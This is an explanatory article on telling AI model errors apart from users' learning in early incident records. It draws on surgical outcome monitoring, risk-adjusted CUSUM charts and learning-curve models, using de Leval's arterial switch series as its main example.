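# Separating Model Failures from User Learning in the Early Outcomes of AI Tools

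## Why early incidents have two causes

When an organisation brings in a new tool, some of the early bad outcomes come from the tool and some from people who have not yet learned to use it. Surgery has long had this problem, because new operations and devices keep arriving and every surgeon has to do a first one. The same problem now occurs with artificial intelligence (AI). A typical AI tool drafts, suggests or classifies something, and a person checks the output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor reads a drafted reply to a patient, or a programmer reads generated code. Here, an incident means any recorded bad outcome of using a tool, whatever caused it, so a count of incidents combines those caused by a poor model with those caused by a poor check. Surgeons and statisticians have worked on separating the two causes for about thirty years, and their methods are the natural place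 to start.

### A surgeon's bad run

Marc de Leval, a heart surgeon at the Hospital for Sick Children in Great Ormond Street, London, faced a version of this problem with his own patients. Between June 1987 and February 1993, he performed 104 arterial switch operations on newborn babies whose aorta and pulmonary artery left the heart from the wrong sides. The operation swaps the two arteries and moves the small coronary arteries that feed the heart muscle. One of the first 52 babies died, then seven of the next 16. De Leval visited a hospital known for its low mortality after patient 55 and again after patient 64, and he retrained at a third hospital after patient 68. One of the remaining 36 babies died.

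In *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*, de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994) asked whether chance, harder cases or de Leval's own performance explained seven deaths in sixteen operations. Chance was an unlikely explanation. If every baby had faced a 2% risk of death, the probability of seven deaths would be about one in a hundred million; at a 10% risk it would be 0.0004. These figures somewhat overstate the case against chance, because the team picked out those sixteen operations after seeing the deaths. But a series of 104 operations contains only 89 stretches of sixteen, and multiplying the probability by 89 still gives roughly one in a million at the 2% risk.

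Testing for harder cases requires distinguishing odds from probability. The team split the series into thirds. In the first third, 1 baby died and 34 lived; in the middle third, 7 died and 28 lived. The probability of death in the middle third was 7 in 35, or 20%. The odds were 7 to 28, or 0.25, because odds divide the deaths by the survivors instead of by everyone. Dividing the middle third's odds by the first third's (1 to 34) gives an odds ratio of 8.5, where 1 would mean no difference. (The paper labels this figure a relative risk, but the ratio of the two risks is 7.) Odds and probabilities are nearly equal for rare events but differ widely for common ones. *Risk-Adjusted Monitoring of Binary Surgical Outcomes* (Steiner, Cook and Farewell, 2001) includes an example in which doubling the odds of death raises one patient's risk from 1.8% to 3.5% and another's from 46% to 63%. Doubling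 the probability itself would give a risk above 100% for anyone already above 50%.

Logistic regression estimates an odds ratio for each factor, which is the amount by which that factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors are held constant. De Leval's team used it to see whether anything they had recorded would reduce the odds ratio of 8.5. They first adjusted for the arrangement of the coronary arteries, which makes some hearts harder to operate on, and the odds ratio rose to 9.9. These harder cases had been about equally common in all three periods. The team also looked at phenoxybenzamine, a drug that relaxes blood vessels. Babies who received it died less often, and de Leval had used it less in the middle period. Adjusting for the drug lowered the odds ratio to 4.8, and adjusting for both factors gave 5.8.

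The team attributed the unexplained part, about half, to "suboptimal performance", which retraining then seemed to correct. This inference by elimination is fragile. Nine deaths are too few to support much regression analysis, and with both factors in the model, a gap as large as the remaining one would appear by chance about one time in seven. The unexplained part also includes the effects of anything nobody recorded. The retraining does not confirm the inference either, because de Leval copied another surgeon's procedure down to its smallest details, so his technique, his drugs and perhaps his skill all changed at once. Results also tend to improve somewhat after the worst stretch of a series, whatever anyone does.

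After the visits to the low-mortality hospital, and before the retraining, de Leval tended to omit phenoxybenzamine, the only factor in his own data that looked protective. The deaths also came too late to be explained by inexperience. A learning curve is the relation between an operator's experience (how many times this person has used this tool before) and their results, and by patient 53 de Leval had good reason to think he had already learned the operation.

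### Model errors and missed errors

De Leval later studied how surgical teams recover from mistakes. The review *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* describes a study in which he and James Reason, an accident theorist, used trained observers to watch 243 arterial switch operations by 21 surgeons at 16 British hospitals. The observers classed a failure as major if it was likely to threaten the baby's life unless someone compensated for it, so harm required both a failure and the lack of a successful correction.

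The same two steps give the basic equation for an AI tool whose output a person checks:

$$\text{harm per use} = e\,(1-c) + i$$

Here $e$ is the model's error rate and $c$ is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the person notices and stops. The last term, $i$, covers errors the person introduces, for instance by "correcting" an output that was right.

Leave $i$ at zero for now, and suppose that somebody records every harm. A model errs in 2% of uses. At first its users catch half of the errors, so 1.0% of uses end in an incident. Some months later they catch 90%, and the rate is 0.2%. Incidents have fallen by four fifths and the model has not changed at all. Other histories produce similar records:

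| | Model error rate | Catch rate | Incidents per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Users learn, model unchanged | 2% | 90% | 20 |
| Model improves, users do not | 0.4% | 50% | 20 |
| Users learn, model gets worse | 4% | 90% | 40 |

The second and third rows look the same in an incident log, however many uses it covers, because a single number cannot determine two unknowns. The last row is more worrying because the model's error rate has doubled, yet anyone watching only incidents would see a success.

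The learning effect is the extra risk that comes from an operator's inexperience with the tool, and it fades with use. In the example, it is 0.8 percentage points at launch, if 90% is as good as the users get. The tool effect is the difference in risk between the tool and an alternative, such as the old way of working, among operators who have finished learning. If the old way led to incidents in 0.5% of cases, the new tool looks twice as dangerous in its first weeks but is less than half as dangerous once users have learned it.

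Separating the two causes requires counting the model's errors before a person corrects them. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) did this in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They took 217 medical notes that software had transcribed from doctors' dictation, and compared each version of each note with a careful transcript of the audio. The software's versions contained 8,161 errors, about 7.4 per hundred words. After professional transcriptionists edited the notes, 461 errors remained, and after the doctors reviewed and signed them, 328 remained. The transcriptionists therefore removed 94% of the errors they received and the doctors 29%. These are net figures, since the human editors also added some mistakes. A catch rate depends on the errors as well as the person checking. The errors that reached the doctors had already got past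 a professional and were probably harder to see, so the doctors' lower rate doesn't show that they check badly.

Without that extra layer of editing, catch rates can be low. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, so the catch rate was about 25% to 35%. The experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026) provides direct evidence that practice helps people judge a model's output. Participants got better over repeated trials at telling when an AI was right, even when the experimenters had reversed its confidence signals so that high confidence meant a likely mistake. Because this was a laboratory task, it doesn't show how much a working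 doctor's catch rate would improve.

Often people check only some of a model's answers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the unreviewed answers as $e(1-R)/(1-b)$, where $e$ is the model's overall error rate, $b$ is the share of answers reviewed, and $R$ is the share of all errors that fall in the reviewed answers. If the overall error rate is 2% and people review 20% of answers, which contain 70% of the errors, the rate among unreviewed answers is 0.75%. The paper warns against comparing such gains across populations with different error rates, and the warning also applies when people check every answer. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% prevents 80 incidents per 10,000 uses when the model errs in 2% of them, but only 8 when it errs in 0.2%.

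### Why the split matters

If the model is at fault, its developer should fix it or the organisation should withdraw it. If users are missing errors they could learn to see, they need training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. Training addresses the overseer's capability, but when a wrong answer looks just like a right one, users may still catch too few errors at their plateau, the level at which further experience brings no more improvement. The remedy then is a better model or a different interface, such as one that shows the model's uncertainty. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that this applies to omissions, because the reader has to notice something that is not there.

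Each wrong diagnosis does a different kind of harm. An organisation that blames the model for its users' inexperience may scrap a tool that was about to outperform the old way of working, and users will then face another learning curve with whatever replaces it. An organisation that blames users for the model's errors will pay for training while the model keeps making errors at the same rate, and may discipline people who were checking as well as anyone could. Steiner, Cook and Farewell describe the surgical version as a trade-off between "innocent doctors investigated" and excess deaths. When de Leval dropped the drug, he changed his practice before he knew what was wrong with it, and may have made things worse.

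Harm to patients from a surgeon's inexperience can sometimes be prevented. Mussa, Drury and colleagues (2016), in *Mentoring new surgeons*, concluded that newly appointed surgeons could become proficient in the arterial switch without worse outcomes for patients if they had mentors, standardised techniques and close teamwork.

### What surgery and AI use share

In both fields the people who assign the work do not assign it at random. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Overall 6.6% of patients died within 30 days, but only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients did. The trainees got the straightforward cases, and when an operation went badly a senior surgeon took over and the case went down under the senior's name. Case mix is the term for how easy or hard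 the cases are that a given operator or tool is handling. Risk adjustment means judging each outcome against the risk that the case carried beforehand. For this centre the estimate came from a logistic regression on the Parsonnet score, a points system for a patient's condition before surgery:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.68 + 0.077 \times \text{score}$$

A patient with a score of 0 has a 2.5% risk of death. Each point multiplies the odds of death by 1.08, so the risk is 86% at a score of 71, the highest in the data. The published equation has a coefficient of 0.77, but only 0.077 reproduces the paper's own risks.

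Case mix is one source of confounding. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Charig, 1995) quotes a definition in which confounding arises when exposure and outcome are both "strongly associated with a third variable". Case mix can reverse a comparison. In a well-known set of kidney stone data, a keyhole method succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%, yet open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Surgeons had used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat by either method.

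AI tools raise the same difficulty. Anthropic (2026) examined conversations with its model Claude, using Claude to judge whether each one succeeded. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 points with further controls such as country and choice of model. Learning could explain the gap, but so could early adopters having been more skilled from the start or, as Anthropic points out, the absence from the data of people who got poor results and left. Months since sign-up are also a crude measure of experience, which depends on how many times someone has used the tool.

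If bad outcomes are rare, a short record reveals little about the true risk. De Leval's one death in 52 patients was compatible with a true risk as high as 10%. It is also unclear how much of the past record to count. De Leval could truthfully have told the parents of patient 65 that 4 of his last 10 patients had died, or that 6 of his last 64 had. The choice is even harder with AI tools, because a developer can update the model between uses.

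Near misses give a monitoring team more events to count. De Leval's team recorded a near miss when a baby had to go back on the heart-lung machine after an attempt to wean it off. With deaths and near misses combined, their monitoring chart would have raised its alarm at patient 59 instead of patient 64. For an AI tool, the obvious near miss is an error that the user caught, provided somebody records it. An outcome measure can also become less useful over time. *Performance monitoring of the arterial switch operation* (Jensen, Ntsinjana and colleagues, 2015) reviewed three decades of the operation at de Leval's hospital and found that deaths within 30 days had fallen from 23% to 1%. In the last decade, three babies died within 30 days and six more died between 30 and 90 days, so the traditional 30-day count missed two thirds of the deaths in the first 90 days.

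Some deaths are stronger evidence than others that something has gone wrong. The likelihood ratio measures this strength by dividing the probability of an outcome if things have got worse by its probability if they have not. If "worse" means a doubling of the odds of death, then death becomes nearly twice as probable for the patient at 1.8% risk, a likelihood ratio of almost 2. For the patient at 46% risk, the ratio is only about 1.4, because death was already fairly likely. The risk-adjusted CUSUM (RA-CUSUM) chart adds up the logarithms of these ratios case by case.

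## Charting outcomes against the risk of each case

One death is weak evidence that a surgeon's results have got worse, even if the patient's risk was low. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up such evidence over many cases. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for monitoring factory production, and de Leval's team were among the first to apply it to surgery.

### The running total

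After each case, the chart adds a score to a running total. Failures have positive scores and successes have negative ones. If the total would fall below zero, it stays at zero instead:

$$X_t = \max(0,\; X_{t-1} + W_t), \qquad X_0 = 0$$

Here $X_t$ is the total after case $t$, and $W_t$ is the score for that case. The chart signals when the total reaches a fixed control limit. Someone then looks into the recent cases, and the total usually restarts from zero.

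Each score is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Suppose that every patient has a 5% risk of death, and a hospital wants to know if the odds of death double, which would raise the risk to 9.5%. Doubled odds make a death 1.9 times as probable, so a death scores log 1.9, or 0.64. They make survival slightly less probable, so a survival scores −0.05. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, set the control limit at 2.9 for this level of risk. It would take five deaths in a row to raise the total from zero past that limit.

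Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so a total of 2.9 means that the outcomes since the total last left zero are about 18 times as probable under doubled odds as under normal ones. Chance alone will eventually produce a total this high, because the chart begins a new test whenever the total returns to zero. With a limit of 2.9, this happens about once in every 1,300 patients.

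The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a later decline. Without it, a surgeon with 20 deaths in 400 patients, the expected number, would have a total of about −5.7. If the surgeon's results then became much worse, the total would return to zero only after nine deaths in quick succession.

### Scores that depend on the patient

A plain CUSUM gives every death the same score. The risk-adjusted version, which Steiner and colleagues introduced, uses each patient's own risk of death before the operation, $p$. The chart compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the patient's odds of death are $p/(1-p)$, as the risk model predicts. Under the second, something has multiplied those odds by $R$, which makes the probability of death $Rp/(1-p+Rp)$. The scores are again the logarithms of the likelihood ratios:

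$$W = \log\frac{R}{1-p+Rp} \ \text{ after a death}, \qquad W = \log\frac{1}{1-p+Rp} \ \text{ after a survival}$$

With $R = 2$, the denominator is simply $1+p$. A patient with a Parsonnet score of 0 has a risk of about 2.5%, so a death scores 0.67 and a survival −0.024. A patient with a Parsonnet score of 50 has a risk of about 54%, so a death scores only 0.26 and a survival −0.43. A short series of patients might look like this:

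| Patient | Risk beforehand | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | Survives | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | Dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 54% | Dies | +0.26 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 54% | Survives | −0.43 | 0.50 |

The difference between the two scores is always log 2, or 0.69, whatever the patient's risk. In effect, every patient lowers the total by an amount that depends on their risk, and every death adds 0.69. A surgeon who takes on dangerous cases gets a larger deduction for each one, which offsets the larger number of deaths.

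For the lowest-risk patients, about 28 survivals offset what one death adds to the total. If the surgeon is performing as expected, one patient in 40 dies, so the total tends to fall to zero and stay near it. If the odds of death have doubled, one patient in 21 dies, and the total tends to climb.

### Two surgeons whose signals disappeared

Steiner and colleagues tried the method on the 6,994 heart operations at the British centre described earlier. Of those patients, 461 died within 30 days of surgery. They fitted the risk model to the first 2,218 operations, from 1992 and 1993, and then ran the charts from 1994 onward as if they had been monitoring the surgeons at the time. They used one chart to look for a doubling of the odds of death and another to look for a halving.

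Charting improvements also helps keep the chart for deteriorations accurate. If results improve and nobody updates the risk model, the expected number of deaths will be too high, and a later decline in results will not show until it has cancelled out the earlier improvement. A signal of improvement is therefore a reason to re-estimate the risks.

Without risk adjustment, the trainee surgeons' chart signalled an improvement around March 1995, which might have led a hospital to tell other surgeons to copy their methods. An experienced surgeon's chart signalled a deterioration just before the end of 1994, which might have led to an investigation. Both signals disappeared when the team adjusted for risk, because the trainees had been getting easier patients and the experienced surgeon harder ones. All of them were performing about as expected.

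The evidence is a little weaker for the experienced surgeon. To see how much the charts depended on the risk model, the team refitted it to 1,000 random resamples of the early data. The trainees' chart stayed inside its limits even towards the extremes of these resamples. At the 95th percentile, the experienced surgeon's chart briefly crossed its upper limit in mid-1995.

The Parsonnet score is fixed before surgery, so adjusting for it cannot correct for the failing operations that senior surgeons took over from trainees. Even the adjusted chart probably makes the trainees' results look somewhat better than they were. The same bias can affect an AI tool's results if users give up on the tool halfway through a difficult task and the organisation records the outcome as their own work.

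### Setting the control limit

A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. The usual measure of both is the average run length, the average number of cases before a chart signals. It should be long while results are normal and short once they worsen. Steiner and colleagues calculated that a limit of 4.5 would produce a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years at that centre. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would signal after 215 patients on average.

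They compared this with a chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths, so that a death scores $1-p$ and a survival scores $-p$. At the same rate of false alarms, that chart took 485 patients to detect doubled odds of death. Its scores average zero while results are normal, so the total can drift upwards by chance, and the limit has to be high enough to allow for this. Likelihood scores average less than zero while results are normal, which pulls the total back down. For this centre's patients, doubled odds would mean very roughly one extra death in every 20 operations, so the likelihood chart would signal after about ten extra deaths and the observed-minus-expected chart after more than twenty.

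The figure of 9,600 is too high. Steiner's team calculated it by rounding the running total to one of about 250 values. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, repeated the calculation with up to 80,000 values and got 7,388, which 100 million simulated runs confirmed. The detection time hardly changed. With a slightly higher limit, Wittenberg's chart took 209 patients to detect doubled odds.

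The time to an alarm varies widely around these averages. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing had changed. The average time to a false alarm was 6,967 patients, but half of the alarms came within 4,824 and a quarter within 2,063. When the odds of death doubled at the start, half of the charts signalled within 174 patients, but a quarter took more than 263. At this limit, an organisation that monitors 100 surgeons, each with 200 patients a year, should expect two or three false alarms a year across all its charts.

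The right limit depends on case mix, even though the scores already allow for it. High-risk patients move the total further in both directions, so a surgeon who treats many of them will reach a given limit sooner by chance. Wittenberg set a limit that would give one false alarm every 7,500 patients for the centre as a whole. The same limit gave one about every 6,100 patients for the surgeon with the riskiest patients and about every 10,800 for the surgeon with the safest. When these two surgeons had separate limits, set to equalise their false alarm rates, the chart took 179 patients to detect doubled odds for the first surgeon and 267 for the second.

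Wittenberg also simulated a switch to much riskier patients with no change in the surgeon's performance, and the chart gave a false alarm 149 patients later. In another simulation, a decline in performance doubled the odds of death just as the patients became much lower-risk, and the chart missed it. These are single runs chosen as illustrations, and the first was unlucky, because even with the riskier patients false alarms would come only about once every 4,300 patients on average. But both simulations support Wittenberg's advice to recalculate the limit as the case mix changes or to monitor the case mix as well.

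*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) proposed choosing the chart's limit by simulation. A hospital simulates many years of normal results with its own number and mix of patients, and records the highest total the chart reaches in each year. To have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it picks the limit that only 5% of the simulated years exceed. But the method doesn't solve the problem of having too little data. With seven patients a year, which Hubig and colleagues took as typical of small hospitals, most charts failed to signal within the year even when results had got worse. For small hospitals with low-risk patients, the simulation produced a limit of zero, so the chart signalled after every patient.

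Estimating the risk model also takes data. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, repeatedly drew samples of 760 heart patients, with about 50 deaths in each, and used each sample to set up a chart meant to give a false alarm every 1,000 patients on average. The actual average ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate, and relatively little came from the adjustment for individual risk. With about 100 deaths per sample, raising the chart's alarm limit from about 2.7 to 2.84 would keep the average gap between false alarms at 1,000 patients or more for 95% of samples, but would also slow detection.

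Someone also has to choose $R$, the size of the change to look for. Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inspecting the quality of care* that most people use 2 without a practical reason. They also describe a delay in the Dutch audit of bowel cancer surgery, which counts deaths within 90 days, so each patient's result takes 90 days to reach the chart, whatever limit is chosen. Errors in code or legal documents may take longer to come to light.

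### A chart that is easier to read

Many surgeons prefer the variable life-adjusted display, which plots the running total of expected minus observed deaths, with no lower limit. If every patient has a 5% risk, each survival raises the line by 0.05 and each death lowers it by 0.95, so 19 survivals offset one death. A level line means results are as expected, and a falling line means they are worse.

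O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in a paper also called *Debate*, recommended the display for general surgery because it is easy to build and understand. They argued that surgeons might want to reflect on a worrying trend before it becomes statistically significant, because waiting could lead to deaths. They acknowledged that readers are tempted to treat the height of the line as lives saved or lost, and that a run of good outcomes can hide a run of bad ones because the display has no floor.

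Steiner and Woodall replied with simulations of the same scenarios. In one, surgeons whose patients had a 10% risk of death performed normally for 93 patients and then had six deaths in a row. At patient 100, the CUSUM was past its limit in every simulation, while the display was past its limit in only 32%. At that risk, each death adds about 0.60 to the CUSUM, so six deaths add nearly 3.6, which is above the limit of 3.4 even if the total starts from zero. After five deaths, the result would have depended on the total beforehand.

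Neither method detected small changes well. When the risk rose from 10% to 12.5% after 100 patients, the CUSUM was past its limit at patient 200 in 12% of simulations and the display in 7%. When the risk was 2% from the start instead of the expected 1%, the display was past its limit in more simulations than the CUSUM for the first 50 patients, but by patient 200 the CUSUM was past its limit in 32% and the display in 21%.

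Steiner and Woodall suggested showing surgeons the display while a risk-adjusted CUSUM runs in the background to produce the signals. This compromise would suit a new tool because the slope of the display shows roughly when results began to improve, a possible sign of learning. A CUSUM alone would not show this, since its floor erases the history of good periods.

### What a signal leaves open

A signal means that more patients have died than the risk model predicted, but it doesn't identify the cause. Steiner and colleagues recommended that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind each signal, because the fault might lie with the surgeon, with care before or after the operation, or with the risk model.

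A risk model can be wrong because it leaves something out. The Parsonnet score omits lung disease and how hard the coronary arteries are to operate on, so a surgeon whose patients often have these problems will look worse than they should. Models also become outdated as surgery improves. O'Neill and colleagues describe a model for children's heart surgery that slightly underestimated the risk of the most dangerous cases, which made one British centre look worse than it was.

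The Parsonnet score omits both factors for a good reason. They depend on judgement, and a surgeon who exaggerated them, knowingly or not, could always appear to do better than predicted. It would not take much exaggeration, because nine extra points double a patient's predicted odds of death in the centre's risk model. High blood pressure, diabetes and morbid obesity are worth three points each, so if a surgeon wrongly recorded all three for every patient, the patients' odds of death could be twice the normal level and the surgeon would still look average.

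Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have used CUSUM charts to alert hospitals across England to high death rates for particular conditions and procedures. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined 154 alerts that the national regulator had followed up. In their own reviews, the hospitals found problems with care alone in 33% of cases, with both care and the coding of patients' records in 36%, and with coding alone in 14%. They attributed 2% to an unusual case mix and found nothing to improve in 11%.

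The low figure for case mix is encouraging, because hospitals had a motive to blame their patients' condition. But the reviews had no comparison group. They typically covered two dozen patients' notes, and a careful reading of that many might find something to improve in any hospital. The hospitals thought that failings in care could have affected patients' outcomes in only 25% of cases. The process was also slow. Typically, the alert letter went out 15 weeks after the death rate crossed the threshold, and the review of patients' notes took a year.

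Risk adjustment can also hide a bad decision. If a surgeon operates on someone who was too ill for surgery, the death looks unsurprising on the chart. Steiner and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether the surgeon understood the risk, even if the operation was technically sound. With an AI tool, the equivalent question is whether the user should have given it the task.

When an operation is new, a signal is ambiguous in another way. Suppose a hospital bases its risk model on the old operation and charts the first hundred uses of the new one. The total will climb if the new operation is more dangerous or if the surgeons are still learning it. The scores are the same either way because the model predicts death from the patient's condition alone. Telling these causes apart requires a baseline that allows for inexperience. Other CUSUM charts address a related problem by trying to identify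 when learning ends.

### Risk scores for AI tasks

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, used a CUSUM chart to monitor an AI model that looks for breast cancer in X-ray images. They gave the model 100 examinations a day, all from women without cancer, and charted its specificity, the share it correctly called negative. After 60 days they began filtering noise out of the images, and specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. With one choice of settings, the chart detected the change in about four days on average, with a false alarm roughly every 990 days. *AIM-CU*, a software tool for this kind of monitoring, calculates suitable settings from the false-alarm rate an organisation will accept.

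Because the researchers compared the model's answers directly with the truth, no doctor's learning could have affected the result. The model hadn't changed either, but the chart had no risk adjustment, so a change in the images looked the same as a change in the model. It is also unclear whether the filter was an improvement, because a model that calls more images negative may miss more cancers, and the test included no cancers. Several of these researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in a model's inputs as well as in its performance.

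A prior risk score for an AI task would serve the same purpose as the Parsonnet score, estimating the probability of an incident from facts available before the model produces anything. For a tool that writes up medical consultations, these might include the length of the recording, the background noise, the number of speakers and the medical specialty. For a programming tool, they might include the size of the codebase, the number of files to change and whether automatic tests exist. The organisation would collect tasks with known outcomes and use logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of an incident.

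A score like this should not include the user's experience if the aim is to detect the effects of inexperience. A model that predicted more incidents for beginners would deduct more from the total for each of their tasks, and the chart would no longer show the learning effect. Experience should be a separate term in the analysis so that its effect can be estimated.

The organisation should also record the score before anyone sees the model's output. A user who has just received a bad answer is likely to decide that the task was hard, much as a surgeon might exaggerate a patient's risk after a death. The model's performance can also distort automatic measures. Suppose the score includes the model's stated confidence, and an update makes the model less accurate and less confident. The recorded risk will rise along with the true risk, and the extra incidents will look expected on the chart.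 The number of times a user had to rephrase a request has a similar flaw, because it partly measures how badly the model performed. If another AI model assigns the scores, the organisation should give it only the request and keep using the same version of it.

Such a score is hard to build when incidents are rare. Jones and Steiner found large errors when the data used to build a score included 50 deaths. If 1% of uses lead to an incident, collecting 50 incidents takes about 5,000 uses, and at 0.2% it takes about 25,000. The developer may have updated the model several times by then.

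Without a risk score, an organisation can use a plain CUSUM, which assumes the same risk for every task. Steiner and colleagues note that this was reasonable for de Leval's operations because none of the recorded factors had a significant effect on the failure rate, although with nine deaths in the series, such an effect could easily have gone undetected. The assumption is riskier for AI tools because people change what they use them for. Suppose that easy tasks lead to incidents 1% of the time and hard tasks 5% of the time. At first a fifth of the tasks are hard, so the overall rate is 1.8%. As users gain confidence they bring harder work, until half of the tasks are hard and the rate is 3%. A plain CUSUM set to detect a doubling from 1.8% tends to climb whenever the rate is above about 2.6%, so it will eventually signal even though neither the model nor the users have got worse. Separate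 charts for easy and hard tasks would avoid this, but each would include fewer incidents and take longer to detect a real change.

Even with a good risk score, a new tool is hard to chart. Prathapan and colleagues note that a CUSUM needs an initial period of normal performance to set its baseline, but the first weeks with an AI tool are not normal because users are still learning. In the earlier example, users' learning cut incidents from 1% of uses to 0.2% while the model's error rate stayed at 2%. If the organisation uses the 1% as its baseline and sets the chart to detect a doubling of the odds of an incident, the total will tend to climb only when the incident rate is above about 1.4%. Once users catch 90% of errors, the model's error rate could rise from 2% to about 14% before that happens. A chart for detecting improvements would probably have signalled as users learned and prompted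 a new baseline, but it could not have shown whether the users or the model had improved.

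## Modelling how operators improve with practice

A chart set up while users are still learning has no stable baseline. A model of the learning curve can supply one by estimating how the risk of an incident should fall with each use. Three quantities describe such a curve: the operator's starting level, rate of improvement and plateau. The plateau matters most for deciding whether to keep a tool, but it is the hardest to estimate because the estimate depends on late cases, which a new tool does not have yet.

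### Two shapes with different plateaus

Most models use one of two formulas. Let $n$ be the operator's experience, $a$ the plateau, $b$ the extra risk at the first case and $r$ the rate of improvement. The risk of an incident is then

$$a + b\exp(-rn) \ \text{ (exponential)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad a + b(n+1)^{-r} \ \text{ (power law)}$$

On an exponential curve, each case removes the same fraction of the remaining extra risk, meaning the risk above the plateau. With a plateau of 5%, 10 points of extra risk and a rate of 0.04, the total risk starts at 15% and the extra risk halves about every 17 cases. On a power-law curve, each halving takes more cases than the last. With a plateau of 2%, 32 points of extra risk and a rate of 0.5, the extra risk halves between the first case and the fourth, again by the 16th, and again by the 64th.

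| Previous cases | Exponential, plateau 5% | Power law, plateau 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 34.0% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Between 10 and 100 previous cases, the two curves stay within about half a percentage point of each other. They are far apart for the first few cases, but even there the exponential curve predicts 1.3 incidents in ten cases and the power law predicts 1.8, a difference too small to detect in a single operator's record. If the old way of working led to incidents in 4% of cases, whether the new tool looked worse or better in the long run would depend on which formula was used.

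*Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* (Papachristofi, Jenkins and Sharples, 2016) found the same thing in real data. It examined 727 consecutive operations to clear old clots from the arteries of the lungs, which three surgeons performed at the British national centre between 1997 and 2011. The two formulas fitted the deaths in hospital about equally well, but the exponential curve put the surgeons' plateaus at 6.7%, 3.5% and 1.8%, while the power law put them at less than one in 100 million, 0.02% and 0.8%. The team preferred the exponential because experts had suggested 2% to 5%, but there may be no such outside knowledge for a new AI tool.

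*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models experience as the set of situations a learner has mastered. If there are 20 equally common situations and one encounter is enough to master each, the chance that the next case is unfamiliar falls by a twentieth of its current value with every case, so the curve is exponential. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the curve is a power law, because the rare ones take a long time to turn up. A situation that arises once in 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of still being new to someone who has handled 1,000. On this account, users of an AI tool with a long tail of unusual errors would keep learning for a very long time. But this relies on a strong assumption about people, that mastering one situation never helps with another.

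### The cost of learning

The cost of learning is the number of extra incidents that occur because an operator has not yet reached their plateau. To calculate it, take the risk at each level of experience, subtract the plateau, and add up the differences:

$$\text{cost over } N \text{ cases} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \big[\,\text{risk}(n) - a\,\big]$$

For the operator on the exponential curve, the extra risk is 10 percentage points at the first case, 9.6 at the second, 9.2 at the third, and so on. Over 100 cases, this adds up to 2.5 extra incidents, 1.4 of them in the first 20 cases. An operator already at the plateau would have five incidents over the same 100 cases, so the curve predicts 7.5 in all.

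The power law predicts almost the same total, 7.9, but divides it differently, with 5.9 incidents due to learning and 2 that would have happened anyway. An organisation could know exactly how many incidents it had without knowing how many of them extra practice would have prevented.

For one operation, surgeons have directly estimated how many complications were due to learning. *Learning Curve and Associated Morbidity of Minimally Invasive Esophagectomy* (2019) examined consecutive patients at four European hospitals who had keyhole surgery to remove the gullet. Its main outcome was a leak where the surgeon had rejoined the digestive tract. The team reported the results again in a review, *Learning curve and postoperative outcomes of minimally invasive esophagectomy*. Among 646 patients, leaks occurred in 18.8% of operations during the learning period and 4.5% after it ended, at 119 cases.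 The team attributed 36 leaks to learning, or 10.1% of the patients in the learning period. That implies about 356 such patients, and multiplying 356 by the difference between the two leak rates would give 51 leaks instead of 36. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the method, even with a clear outcome and a large effect.

### When does learning end?

Neither formula ever quite reaches its plateau, so neither says when learning is over. Papachristofi and colleagues added a fourth quantity, the length of the learning period, $\tau$. Their two-phase model uses a curve up to operation $\tau$ and a flat line afterwards:

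$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \begin{cases} \beta\exp(-k(\tau-x)) & \text{if } x < \tau \\ \beta & \text{if } x \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the risk of death, $x$ is the operation's place in the surgeon's series, $k$ is the rate of learning and $\beta$ is the log odds of death at the plateau. The team also adjusted for the patient's age.

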